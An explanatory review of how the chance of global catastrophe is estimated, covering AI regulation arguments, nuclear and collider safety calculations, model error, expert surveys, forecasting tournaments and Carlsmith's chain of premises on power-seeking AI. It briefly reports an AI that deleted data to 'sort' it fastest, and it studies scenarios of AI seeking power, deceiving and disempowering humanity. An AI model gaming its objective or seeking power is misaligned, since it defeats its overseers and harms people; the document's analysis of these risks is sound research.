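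In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that restrictions on AI development are unnecessary and likely to increase the risk of extinction. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they warn that drastic measures designed for an uncontrollable superintelligence could make matters much worse if AI turns out to be an ordinary technology.

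A reader of the 2024 essay asked whether uncertainty also weakens the case against restrictions. If nobody can estimate the risk well enough to justify restrictions, it is hard to see how anyone can know that restrictions would increase it. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that people can sometimes tell whether a policy will raise or lower a risk without knowing how large the risk is. But this answer needs evidence about the effects of restrictions, just as the case for imposing them does.

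### The dispute over AI regulation

The legal scholar Matthew Tokson (2024) applies maximin to AI in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, an article for Lawfare. He argues that when a new technology creates a nontrivial risk of catastrophe, regulators should choose the policy with the best worst-case outcome, even if they cannot calculate the risk. He cites a survey in which, by his account, most AI experts put the chance of extinction or something equally bad at 10% or more. Governments already act on uncertain dangers such as climate change and pandemics, and he sees no reason to treat AI differently.

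Tokson was replying to Narayanan and Kapoor, who hold that a state should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They compare the case for restricting AI to Pascal's wager, in which an infinite reward makes belief in God worthwhile however unlikely God's existence is. By that reasoning, they say, if extinction is bad enough, any probability of it makes preventing it everyone's top priority. They would prefer governments to adopt policies that are useful even if the risk turns out to be negligible. Tokson objects that their principle about freedom would invalidate much existing law.

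Tokson also argues that the risk can be estimated by breaking it into steps and looking for precedents. AI already outperforms people at chess and on many standardised tests. One system, trained to sort data quickly, learned to delete the data because that was the quickest method. Humans have driven other species to extinction at 100 to 1,000 times the historical rate.

This is hard to reconcile with his use of maximin. Regulators with good estimates can calculate expected losses and don't need the rule, while those with bad estimates can't show that the risk is more than trivial. Tokson can avoid this problem if the evidence supports only a rough lower limit on the probability, such as 1%. That would meet the condition that the threat be realistic and also answer the comparison with Pascal's wager, which depends on a probability close to zero.

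Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that international law already obliges states to regulate AI to reduce the risk of extinction. They start from the precautionary principle in the Rio Declaration, which they argue has since spread from the environment to public health and new technology. In 2011 the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea linked precaution to a general duty of due diligence, which applies where there are "plausible indications of potential risks". Druzin and colleagues combine this duty with the right to life in human rights treaties, which they interpret as requiring states to protect people from threats as well as not to kill them. Human rights courts already hear complaints under those treaties, so a claimant would not need a new tribunal.

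The legal basis for precaution is contested, as Druzin and colleagues acknowledge. A World Trade Organization panel found in 2006 that no international court had authoritatively recognised precaution as a general principle of law. Some lawyers think it applies only to the environment, and some think it permits states to regulate without requiring them to. Druzin and colleagues want developers to have to prove that their systems are safe, but they admit that this version of the principle has too little international support. The International Court of Justice declined to shift the burden of proof in a 2010 case about pulp mills.

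They also rely on general agreement that the risk from AI is not zero. A non-zero risk is not enough to create a duty, because the stranger's story in the pub also has a non-zero chance of being true. Their stronger evidence is that many specialists consider the danger serious. Courts would then have to decide how much expert concern makes a danger plausible, which is close to the dispute between Tokson and his opponents.

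Critics of AI regulation say it would sacrifice assured benefits for protection against a speculative danger. Druzin and colleagues quote the legal scholar John McGinnis, who sees "an overwhelming case" against regulating AI for existential risk at present. He argues that AI's benefits are substantial and certain, that there is no consensus that the danger exists, and that regulators will know more later. Daniel Castro and Michael McLaughlin argue that applying the precautionary principle to AI would slow innovation, growth and social progress.

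Druzin and colleagues reply that international law calls for cost-effective measures, meaning the cheapest way to reach a given level of safety, and does not require the benefits to exceed the costs. They add that Sunstein, whose criticism of the precautionary principle these critics draw on, supports a large margin of safety against catastrophes with unknown odds. He does, but he also wants regulators to consider what they give up, so he does not support every restriction. McGinnis's advice to wait, like any case for delay, depends on regulators learning enough while they can still prevent the danger.

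The critics also rely on a judgement about probability, because a benefit can outweigh a catastrophe only if the catastrophe is unlikely enough. Calling the danger remote is such a judgement, even without a number. In the payoff table, allowing the system is better in expectation only if the chance of danger is below about 4%.

Kapoor and Narayanan have since made a more practical case, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026). They accept that precaution is sometimes justified, but want stronger reasons for it when it limits the freedom of people who have done no harm, bypasses normal lawmaking or replaces a less restrictive alternative. They cite the American government's past restrictions on exporting encryption software and its criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. The restrictions were meant to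 hinder criminals, but encryption later became the basis of online banking and shopping.

Kapoor and Narayanan also doubt that restrictions on AI would last. Nuclear weapons need enriched uranium, which is hard to get, whereas the main techniques for building AI are widely known and openly available models are only months behind the best. Keeping dangerous abilities from spreading would therefore take ever stricter controls, perhaps including licences for each new model. The two would rather build resilience, for example by helping hospitals and power grids find weaknesses in their software and by screening orders for synthetic DNA. They admit that governments have done little of this. Their examples all concern people who misuse AI, and such defences might do less against a system that its own developers could not control.

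## Estimating the probability of a disaster that has never happened

Insurers estimate the chance of a house fire by counting past fires. Scientists can't do this for a disaster that would leave no survivors, so they have to argue from theory, smaller events, or humanity's survival so far. At least twice, physicists have had to consider whether their own work might destroy the world. They could use well-tested laws of nature in their calculations, which makes these cases easier than AI or engineered diseases, but the resulting estimates still caused a lot of confusion.

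### Whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere

In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller asked a small group at Berkeley whether an atomic bomb might heat the air enough for nitrogen nuclei to fuse. The energy released might heat more air, until the whole atmosphere had burned. Robert Oppenheimer, who soon became head of the Los Alamos laboratory, reported the concern to his superior, Arthur Compton. Meanwhile Hans Bethe did a calculation and found the reaction "just incredibly unlikely", as he recalled in a 1991 interview printed in Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*.

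A nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere only if fusion heated the air faster than the hot air radiated energy away. Teller and two colleagues compared these rates in a secret report in 1946, the year after the first test, and found that the losses were always greater. They admitted a "distant probability" that the burning might spread in some more complicated way. Wiescher and Langanke point out in *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (2024) that nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so at the time of the first test physicists could not strictly call ignition impossible. Researchers at Oak Ridge measured this in the 1950s and found that fusion was even less likely than Teller had assumed.

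Bethe (1946) gave the public a simpler argument. The air around a bomb reaches about a million degrees, while the centre of an ordinary star is about 20 million degrees, and even there the most important reactions take millions of years. He still wanted a detailed study before any test of an improved bomb. The Livermore weapons laboratory later repeated the calculations. *LLL Comments on the Ultimate Catastrophe* (Batzel, 1975) describes a simulated 375-megaton explosion in which the burning air added less than 2.5% to the bomb's energy before the reactions stopped.

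None of these studies gave a probability of catastrophe. The famous number comes from a 1959 magazine article by the novelist Pearl Buck, quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*. According to Buck, Compton said that he would have stopped the project if the calculated chance of vaporising the Earth had exceeded "approximately three in one million", and that it was slightly lower. Horgan gives the figure as one in three million, which is nine times smaller than Buck's. Bethe replied in 1976 that Buck had completely misunderstood Compton, and that ignition was "not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible".

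Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, tried to trace the three-in-a-million figure and found nothing in the 1946 report from which anyone could have derived it. Bethe told him through an intermediary that Compton had probably made it up "off the top of his head". Kent knew of no attempt by Compton to correct the article, and inferred that Compton probably did give the figure. If so, the calculated chance is almost certainly fictitious, but the limit may sincerely state the risk Compton would have accepted in wartime. With about 2.3 billion people alive then, a three-in-a-million chance comes to roughly 7,000 expected deaths, without counting future generations.

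### The collider reviews at Brookhaven

In 1999 Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York was preparing to smash gold nuclei together in its new Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC). Some people feared that the collisions might create a black hole, or push empty space into a lower-energy state that would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything. The fear that got the most attention was that the collisions might produce strangelets, hypothetical lumps of matter that might convert ordinary nuclei into more strange matter until nothing was left of the Earth.

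Jaffe, Busza and colleagues relied mainly on theory in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*. A strangelet disaster can happen only if strange matter is stable in bulk, very small lumps of it last long enough, collisions can make such lumps, and the lumps have a negative charge, so that they attract nuclei. Jaffe and colleagues thought each of these conditions unlikely.

They also used the cosmic-ray argument. Cosmic rays are fast particles that have been colliding with one another and with the Moon for billions of years. About 10^47 collisions comparable to RHIC's have happened close enough for their effects to have reached the Earth, and RHIC would add about 2 × 10^11 in ten years. If none of the natural collisions destroyed the vacuum, the chance that RHIC would do so is at most about 2 × 10^−36. For strangelets, they estimated that the Moon has survived about 10^28 collisions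 between iron nuclei on its surface.

The strangelet version of the argument has gaps. A strangelet created when a cosmic ray hits the stationary Moon keeps moving fast and may break up before it stops, whereas two beams that collide head-on can leave one almost at rest. Dar, De Rujula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, avoided this problem by considering cosmic rays that collide with each other in space. Slow strangelets from those collisions would eventually end up in new stars and make them explode, and astronomers see too few exploding stars for this to happen often. They concluded that the chance of disaster over RHIC's ten years was less than 2 × 10^−8. But this bound assumes that strangelets last long enough to reach a star. Kent suggested, in a passage quoted in *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016), that strangelets lasting between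 a millionth of a second and a million years could destroy the Earth from inside a collider, while almost none made in space would last long enough to leave a visible trace.

Jaffe and colleagues found such assumptions contrived. They added that a hole in the cosmic-ray argument does not make dangerous strangelets any more likely, because the theoretical reasons against them remain.

Kent mainly objected to how the physicists interpreted their own numbers. With 6 billion people alive, a bound of 2 × 10^−8 allows up to 120 expected deaths, and the most cautious bound in the Brookhaven review, 1 in 100,000, allows 60,000. An early version of the review had said that a bound of about 1 in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error". Jaffe and colleagues removed the reassurances from the revised version and declined to say what risk would be acceptable. Dar and colleagues wrote that it would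 be safe to run RHIC for 500 million years, but over that time their bound of 2 × 10^−9 a year adds up to 1, so it no longer limits the risk. Kent argued that to match existing policy on radiation, the risk would have to be below about 10^−15 a year, even if future generations were not counted.

Kent stresses that these figures are upper limits, not estimates. The true chance of a strangelet disaster could be zero, and a bound of 1 in 100,000 may only mean that the Moon provides too little evidence to set a lower one.

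### The chance that the argument is wrong

A calculated probability assumes that the calculation is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how to include model error, which is the chance that the theory, model or arithmetic behind an estimate is itself wrong. If *X* is the catastrophe and *A* means that the argument is sound, then

*P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A)*

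The safety report gives only *P(X | A)*, the chance of catastrophe if its argument is sound. Suppose this is one in a billion, the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being seriously flawed, and the chance of catastrophe if it is flawed is also 1 in 1,000. The case where the argument is sound then adds about one in a billion to the total probability, and the case where it is flawed adds one in a million. The total is about a thousand times the reported figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw.

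Allowing for model error can raise or lower an estimate. It raises an estimate of one in a billion because almost any other probability is higher. A small chance of a flaw in the analysis barely changes an estimate of 10%.

Ord and colleagues looked for evidence on how often published arguments fail. Journals had retracted about 6 in 100,000 papers in a large medical database, but by one statistical model's estimate, the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted. In a sample from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results contained errors, mostly from rounding or copying. Hospital staff give the wrong dose of medication in about 1–2% of cases, even though lives depend on it.

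These rates don't apply directly to physics. A rounding error will not overturn a conclusion with a safety margin of many orders of magnitude, and medical papers may be less reliable than nuclear theory. But physicists also make large mistakes when the stakes are high. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because they had overlooked how much one form of lithium would contribute. The fallout led to the death of a Japanese fisherman. Ord and colleagues count around 30 steps in the strangelet calculation by Dar and colleagues. If each step has a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of an error somewhere in the calculation is about 0.3%, far larger than the risk being estimated.

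A second argument helps if it can succeed where the first fails. The next table extends the example, with the chance of catastrophe if every argument fails still set at 1 in 1,000.

| Arguments for safety | Chance that all fail | Total risk |
|---|---|---|
| One | 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in 1 million |
| Two, fully independent | 1 in 1 million | About 1 in 500 million |
| Two that share an assumption with a 1 in 10,000 chance of being false | About 1 in 10,000 | About 1 in 10 million |

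In 2008 the physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano assessed the danger from black holes that CERN's Large Hadron Collider might create, using a series of arguments that each matter only if the earlier ones fail. They first argued from several physical theories that any tiny black hole would evaporate at once. If it did not, it would probably keep its electric charge, and charged black holes made by cosmic rays would have stopped inside the Earth long ago, yet the Earth has survived. If black holes could be both stable and neutral, they would either take longer to consume the Earth than the Earth will otherwise last, or already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

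Giddings and Mangano published no probability of disaster, but *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano mentioned a figure below 10^−40 in a talk. The paper objects that the chance of a mistake in such a figure is far larger than the figure itself.

Ord and colleagues admired the CERN analysis but did not think it settled the question. Suppose society would accept 1,000 expected deaths from running the collider, and that an argument this good has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed. With 6.5 billion people alive, the chance of disaster if the argument is flawed would then have to be below 0.15%. They thought nobody had justified a number that low. The reply Jaffe and colleagues made about strangelets is also relevant here, because finding a flaw in a safety argument is not the same as finding a danger. How far that lowers the chance of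 disaster if the argument is flawed depends on what other reasons for safety remain.

Ord and colleagues also apply the formula to their own paper. They calculate that someone who is 90% sure that the method is wrong, and that reports should be taken at face value, should still raise the one-in-a-billion estimate to about one in 10 million.

### What survival shows

How long humanity has survived is evidence about the risk of extinction from natural causes. If the chance of extinction is *p* in every year, the chance of surviving *n* years is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so a high *p* would make a long history very unlikely. In 2019, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall used this reasoning to set an upper limit on the natural extinction rate, given that *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. The table applies the same formula to records of different lengths.

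| Years survived | Yearly risk that leaves a 10% chance of surviving that long | Yearly risk that leaves a one-in-a-million chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2 million (the genus *Homo*) | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 145,000 |
| 200,000 (*Homo sapiens*) | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| 81 (since the first atomic bomb) | 2.8% | 16% |
| 10 | 21% | 75% |

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues concluded that the natural risk of human extinction is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000 a year and probably below 1 in 87,000 a year, or about 1 in 870 per century. Using the longer survival record of the genus Homo lowers the probable upper bound to about 1 in 8,700 per century, close to Ord's estimate of 1 in 10,000 for all natural risks combined this century.

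The bottom rows show why survival so far is weak evidence that a new technology is safe. Eighty-one years without a nuclear extinction are compatible with a dangerously high yearly risk of 2%, and ten safe years with a newer invention rule out very little. The formula also assumes a constant risk, but surviving weak AI systems or crude genetic engineering is poor evidence about much more powerful versions. Humanity's first 200,000 years don't help us estimate these risks either, because nobody faced them then.

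Even the long record may mislead, because people can only look back on a history they survived. If a dangerous universe had a thousand inhabited planets and 999 were destroyed, the people on the last one would see the same unbroken history as people in a safe universe where all thousand lasted. If they reasoned from their own survival alone, they would wrongly conclude that they were safe.

Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out in 2005, five years after RHIC began running, that the cosmic-ray argument had this flaw. It is worst for the collapse of the vacuum, which would spread at the speed of light and leave no survivors, so observers would always find that it had not happened yet. They corrected the argument by using the date the Earth formed, which our survival does not bias in the same way. If planets were often destroyed, most observers would live on planets that formed early, before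 there had been much time for destruction, but the Earth formed fairly late. They concluded that the risk from accelerators was below 10^−12 a year. Ord and colleagues point out that this figure depends on a complicated model of when planets form.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested their bounds against several models of this bias and thought the bias was unlikely to change the bounds much. They also compared the bounds with how long other mammals and early human species lasted. This is a useful check because people would be around to study an extinct mammoth species however long it had survived.

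### Comparing the methods

*An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2020) collects 67 numerical claims about 13 kinds of existential hazard. It rates each estimation method from "very low" to "high" on rigour, handling of uncertainty, accessibility to small research groups, and usefulness for policy.

The doomsday argument is the most widely discussed of the approaches that use no evidence about particular hazards. It treats each person as a random member of all the humans who will ever live. Someone has only a 5% chance of being among the first 5%, so the argument concludes that the number of people still to be born is probably no more than 19 times the number born so far. Different versions have put the chance of extinction anywhere from 20% within a century to below 2.5% over the next 5,100 years. Beard and colleagues rated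 such arguments very low on every criterion except accessibility. Such arguments may still help someone choose a starting probability, which matters more than usual when there is little evidence to revise it.

When researchers have data on smaller events, they can extrapolate to larger ones, as they have done for asteroids, eruptions and deaths from bioterrorism. They can also break an unprecedented disaster into steps that have each happened separately, then multiply the probabilities of those steps. The calculation is clear and easy to check, but it can hide large disagreements about the inputs. Two teams estimated the chance that research on altered influenza viruses would cause a pandemic, using the same simple model of a laboratory infection followed by a failure of containment. Their answers differed by a factor of more than 10 million. Fault trees and Bayesian networks extend this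 step-by-step approach to more complicated chains of events.

Beard and colleagues found no single best method, but they wanted researchers to use structured expert elicitation more, particularly the Delphi technique, in which specialists give estimates, see one another's reasons and then revise their estimates. They also complained that existential risk researchers often keep citing figures from badly applied methods when better estimates exist.

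### Probabilities without much evidence

Some influential probabilities don't come from a formal method. One is the chance of disaster if the argument is flawed, which the model-error formula requires. Ord and colleagues admit that people have very little idea what it should be. In their example, lowering this chance from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in a million cuts the total risk from about 1 in a million to 2 in a billion.

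Thorstad's objection to Chappell's 1% probability for the time of perils applies to any estimate of this kind. He thinks a strong claim that initially looks implausible needs extensive argument before anyone gives it a "nontrivial" probability, meaning one large enough to affect a decision.

A participant in the online discussion illustrated the danger of unsupported probabilities with an example of children guessing how gravity weakens with distance. Suppose 60% correctly choose the second power of distance, 20% choose the 20th power and 20% choose the 200th. Weighting each answer by its share of the vote gives an average power of about 45, which is absurd. Giving every theory a substantial share of belief lets the most extreme one dominate the result.

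Chappell replied that he had used 1% only to illustrate how expected value works. He also argued that refusing to give a number amounts in practice to giving zero, and that people can know zero is wrong without knowing the right figure. He considers confident dismissal a strong claim too, and thinks Thorstad is far too sure, for example, that people will not settle other star systems within the next two thousand years. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) makes a similar point about AI by comparing it with the space shuttle *Challenger*. The engineers who warned against the launch had no large statistical trials to rely on either, and when doing nothing is itself a choice, rough expert judgements may be the only evidence available.

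Having to make a decision does not make an estimate accurate, and Chappell's argument against zero is no reason to prefer 1% to one in a billion. Ord and colleagues offer a partial test in their reply to the objection that their method would forbid even dropping a pencil. Nobody knows of any way a falling pencil could destroy the world, so *not* dropping it seems just as likely to do so, and the two risks cancel. A danger deserves more attention when somebody can describe how it would happen and why one choice makes it more likely than the other. Teller's question about nitrogen met that standard, which justified the calculations that followed but not the figure of three in a million.

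## Expert judgement and forecasts of AI catastrophe

Nearly every published probability of an AI catastrophe is somebody's judgement, because no established theory predicts what advanced AI systems will do. Physicists, by contrast, could use known laws to work out whether a bomb would ignite the atmosphere. Researchers collect judgements about AI through surveys, forecasting tournaments, panels whose members see one another's answers, and arguments that split the question into premises. The answers for this century range from 1 in 30 million to 20%, partly because researchers asked in different ways.

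### Surveys of AI researchers

The research group AI Impacts has repeatedly surveyed people who publish at leading AI conferences. In 2023 it received answers from 2,778 of them, according to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). In one question, the group asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power.

Respondents each saw one of three versions of this question, chosen at random. The median answer was 5% for the plain version, 5% for a version limited to the next hundred years, and 10% for a version in which the cause was people's inability to control AI. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the variants test whether the result depends on the wording, and they support a general figure of 5% or more.

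They also show how rough the answers are. Losing control is only one way AI could cause extinction, so extinction from that cause cannot be more likely than extinction from AI of any kind. Different people saw each version, so no respondent contradicted themselves, but random groups of researchers should have had similar views. Naming a cause may make a disaster easier to imagine. Many people also answer in round numbers, so a slight shift in opinion can move the median from 5% to 10%.

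Surveys reach many people cheaply, but respondents may spend only a few minutes on the question, and nobody rewards them for being right. Respondents who know how to build AI may also know little about how it could cause a disaster. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many AI experts had little exposure to basic ideas in AI safety, and that those who knew the least were the least worried. This could be because learning the arguments makes people worry, or because worried people are more likely to read them.

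### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute sought more careful answers by running an online tournament with 169 people from June to October 2022. About half were superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting political and economic events, mostly over short periods. The others were specialists in AI, nuclear weapons, biology or existential risk. Participants first made forecasts alone, then debated them in teams and revised them. The organisers paid prizes for explanations that teammates found useful.

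They could not wait until 2100 to reward accuracy, so for distant questions they used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting other participants' forecasts. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, had tested this method on questions whose answers could be checked, and found that people scored this way were as accurate as people scored on the real outcomes. On distant questions, however, the method can reward someone for predicting a common opinion that is wrong.

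A summary that Hadshar wrote with the institute gives the median forecasts for AI. In these forecasts, a catastrophe means that AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction means that fewer than 5,000 people remain.

| Outcome | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe | AI specialists | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
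| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction | AI specialists | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The specialists' estimate for extinction by 2100 is about eight times the superforecasters', and their estimate for extinction by 2030 is 200 times as high. Sceptics in the debates argued that killing everyone would be extremely hard, and that an AI would have little reason to hunt down people in remote places. Their opponents replied that there are many possible ways to do it, including engineered diseases, and that an AI might need to succeed only once.

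After four months of argument, the specialists' median forecast for extinction by 2100 had fallen from 6% to 3%, and the superforecasters' from 0.5% to 0.38%. The gap shrank by more than half in percentage points, but the specialists' figure was still about eight times the superforecasters', down from twelve times. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, concluded that neither side had materially moved the other.

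Both groups may have been unusual. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reported that about 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Another commenter pointed out that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, so those who stayed may have been especially open to unconventional ideas. People who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high ones for nuclear weapons and disease, which suggests that the dispute is partly about how fragile the world is.

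The participants who were best at predicting other people's forecasts gave lower estimates of the risk. That would be a reason to trust the superforecasters more if the skill carries over to forecasting the distant future, but Hadshar notes that their advantage came from predicting one another, and they are a small community whose members often talk to each other. The two groups agreed more about what to do, and both gave AI the largest share when the organisers asked how to divide an extra 10,000 dollars among different risks.

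### Scoring and newer forecasts

According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, superforecasters and specialists had been about equally accurate overall on the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had known answers by 2025. Both groups had underestimated AI progress. An AI system reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, an outcome to which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and specialists 8.6%. Across four such measures of AI progress, superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and specialists 24.6%.

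This is some reason to trust the specialists more about how fast AI will improve. It is a weaker reason to trust them about extinction, which also depends on what capable systems would do and how people would respond. The two groups still disagreed widely about extinction when they assumed the same technology. In a survey after the tournament, superforecasters raised their estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 from about 0.2% to 1% when asked to assume that AI able to replace human workers would arrive by 2070, and the specialists raised theirs from 2% to 6%. Accuracy on the resolved questions also had almost no correlation with views on long-term risk.

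The Forecasting Research Institute then brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI and asked them to find out why. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, described the project in an interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). Participants spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on it and mostly came to understand one another's arguments, but their forecasts hardly changed. They also looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and might narrow the disagreement. The answer to the best one would be expected to close only about one percentage point of the gap.

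Both groups thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically important mental work by 2100. The worried group gave a 40% chance of very bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years, and the sceptics gave 30%. These outcomes included extinction and the loss of half the population. Much of the disagreement was therefore about when the danger would come. Sceptics who expect centuries to prepare can accept nearly the same long-run risk and still see little urgency.

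The institute's newer panel, LEAP, forecasts under different assumptions about the speed of AI progress. In its slow scenario for progress until 2030, AI remains a capable assistant, while in its rapid scenario AI matches or beats the best people at mental and physical work. In the panel's survey of May and June 2026, the median expert gave a 2% chance that AI would kill more than 10% of humanity within some five-year period by 2100 if progress was slow, and 10% if it was rapid. The figures for 2030 were 0.08% and 1%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. Forecasters have underestimated AI before, which is a reason to take the figures for rapid progress seriously.

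### The 2026 Delphi study

Members of a Delphi panel answer anonymously, so they can revise their estimates between rounds without pressure to agree with the most prominent specialists. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues ran three Delphi rounds between September and November 2025. The 272 participants came from 37 countries, and 214 finished all three. Each had at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial research contributions. They rated only risks they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people rated each one.

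The study covered 24 risks, from new weapons to AI that works less well for some social groups. For each, participants divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years. The top level, "catastrophic", included harms such as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or civilisation-scale damage to something like democracy or privacy.

Assuming no new safeguards, the panel's average probability of catastrophe was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. The highest averages were 21.5% for AI with dangerous capabilities, such as deception and weapons design, and 21% for weapons and cyberattacks. Both fell to 12% assuming governments and companies took practical, cost-effective precautions. Even then, the panel judged all 24 risks more than 5% likely to cause catastrophe, according to the project's own page, MIT's *Prioritizing the risks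 from Artificial Intelligence*.

Saeri and colleagues warn against adding these figures up. With 24 risks that each had a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 71% if the risks were independent and 5% if the catastrophes always occurred together. The panel did not estimate how much the risks overlap.

A catastrophe in this study also does not have to be irreversible, and the threshold of a million deaths is a tenth of the lower cut-off that Bostrom and Cirkovic suggested for a global catastrophe. The table below compares the study with the other forecasts.

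| Source | Outcome | By | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts | At least 50 deaths or 100 billion dollars of damage | 2050 | 62% |
| Delphi panel, dangerous capabilities | Over a million deaths, over 100 billion dollars lost, or comparable harm | 2030 | 21.5% |
| LEAP experts, rapid progress | Over 10% of humanity dies | 2030 | 1% |
| Tournament's AI specialists | Over 10% of humanity dies | 2030 | 0.35% |
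| Tournament's AI specialists | Fewer than 5,000 people remain | 2030 | 0.02% |

Different definitions explain much of the range but probably not all of it. The LEAP experts thought that if the event in the top row happens by 2050, there is a one-in-four chance that it will happen by 2031. Taking a quarter of 62% gives about a 15% chance by 2031. That is below the Delphi panel's figure for a single risk, even though the threshold is 50 deaths in LEAP and a million in the Delphi study.

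The Delphi panel also counted harms to democracy and privacy, which could explain some of the difference. The response scale may explain more. Someone with no idea what to expect might spread the 100 points evenly over the five levels, which would give catastrophe 20%. A few worried people can also raise the average. If 19 participants say 1% and one says 90%, the average is about 5.5%, while the median is 1%. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for such a study may be more concerned than other experts, and that their specialists had no record of accurate forecasting.

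The ranking of the risks avoids some of these problems because the same scale applied to every risk. But the 95% confidence intervals for the top five overlap, so the study gives little reason to rank any of those five above another.

### Carlsmith's chain of premises

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report made public in 2021, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith divided one route to catastrophe into six premises about the period up to 2070. He estimated the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones were true. He was considering AI systems that are highly capable, make and follow plans, and understand how power works in the world.

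| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Such systems become possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than attractive ones that would seek power in unintended ways | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and do great damage, say over 1 trillion dollars | 65% | 14% |
| They permanently disempower nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
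| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to 5%, but by May 2022 he had raised his estimate to more than 10%. Modest changes to the premises' probabilities are enough to produce such an increase. Raising each of the first five by ten percentage points gives 12%, and lowering each by ten gives 1.8%.

Readers can use the chain to find which step they disagree with. Somebody who thinks safe systems will be fairly easy to build can change the third number and see the effect. But when people estimate a later premise, they easily forget to assume that the earlier ones are true. If safe systems are hard to build and companies are eager to deploy what they have, a damaging failure is more likely than it seems today.

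Adding steps can also lower the result without adding any evidence. Suppose someone would give a premise a probability of 40% if asked directly. If they split it into three steps, each step needs a probability of about 74% to give the same answer. If they cautiously say 60% for each, the premise's probability falls to about 22%. The total risk from AI could also be higher than the chain's result because the chain covers only AI systems that seek power.

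### Ways of surviving

Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne turn the question around in *AI Survival Stories* (2025). They start from the assumption that powerful AI will destroy humanity and ask what could prevent it. They describe four possibilities. Technical barriers might stop AI from becoming powerful enough, or humanity might ban the necessary research. Failing that, powerful systems might have goals that do not lead them to destroy humanity, or people might reliably detect and disable the ones that do. If *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* are the chances of these four, each estimated on the assumption that the earlier ones have failed, then

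*chance of destruction = (1 − a)(1 − b)(1 − c)(1 − d)*

In principle this is the same calculation as Carlsmith's, because every false premise is a way of surviving. But people tend to doubt any specific claim they are given, which lowers the estimated risk if the claims are steps towards disaster and raises it if they are ways of surviving. The next table shows the results for someone who gives every claim the same probability, first for four steps to catastrophe and then for four ways of avoiding it.

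| Probability given to each claim | Risk if the claims are steps to catastrophe | Risk if the claims are ways of surviving |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6% | 6% |
| 40% | 2.6% | 13% |
| 20% | 0.16% | 41% |
| 10% | 0.01% | 66% |

Someone who doubts every item equally, giving each a 20% chance, would get a risk of 0.16% from the list of steps to catastrophe and 41% from the list of ways to survive. These answers contradict each other if each way of surviving is the failure of one step, because someone who gives a step 20% must give its failure 80%. Answering both lists is therefore a useful check, though it cannot show which set of numbers is wrong.

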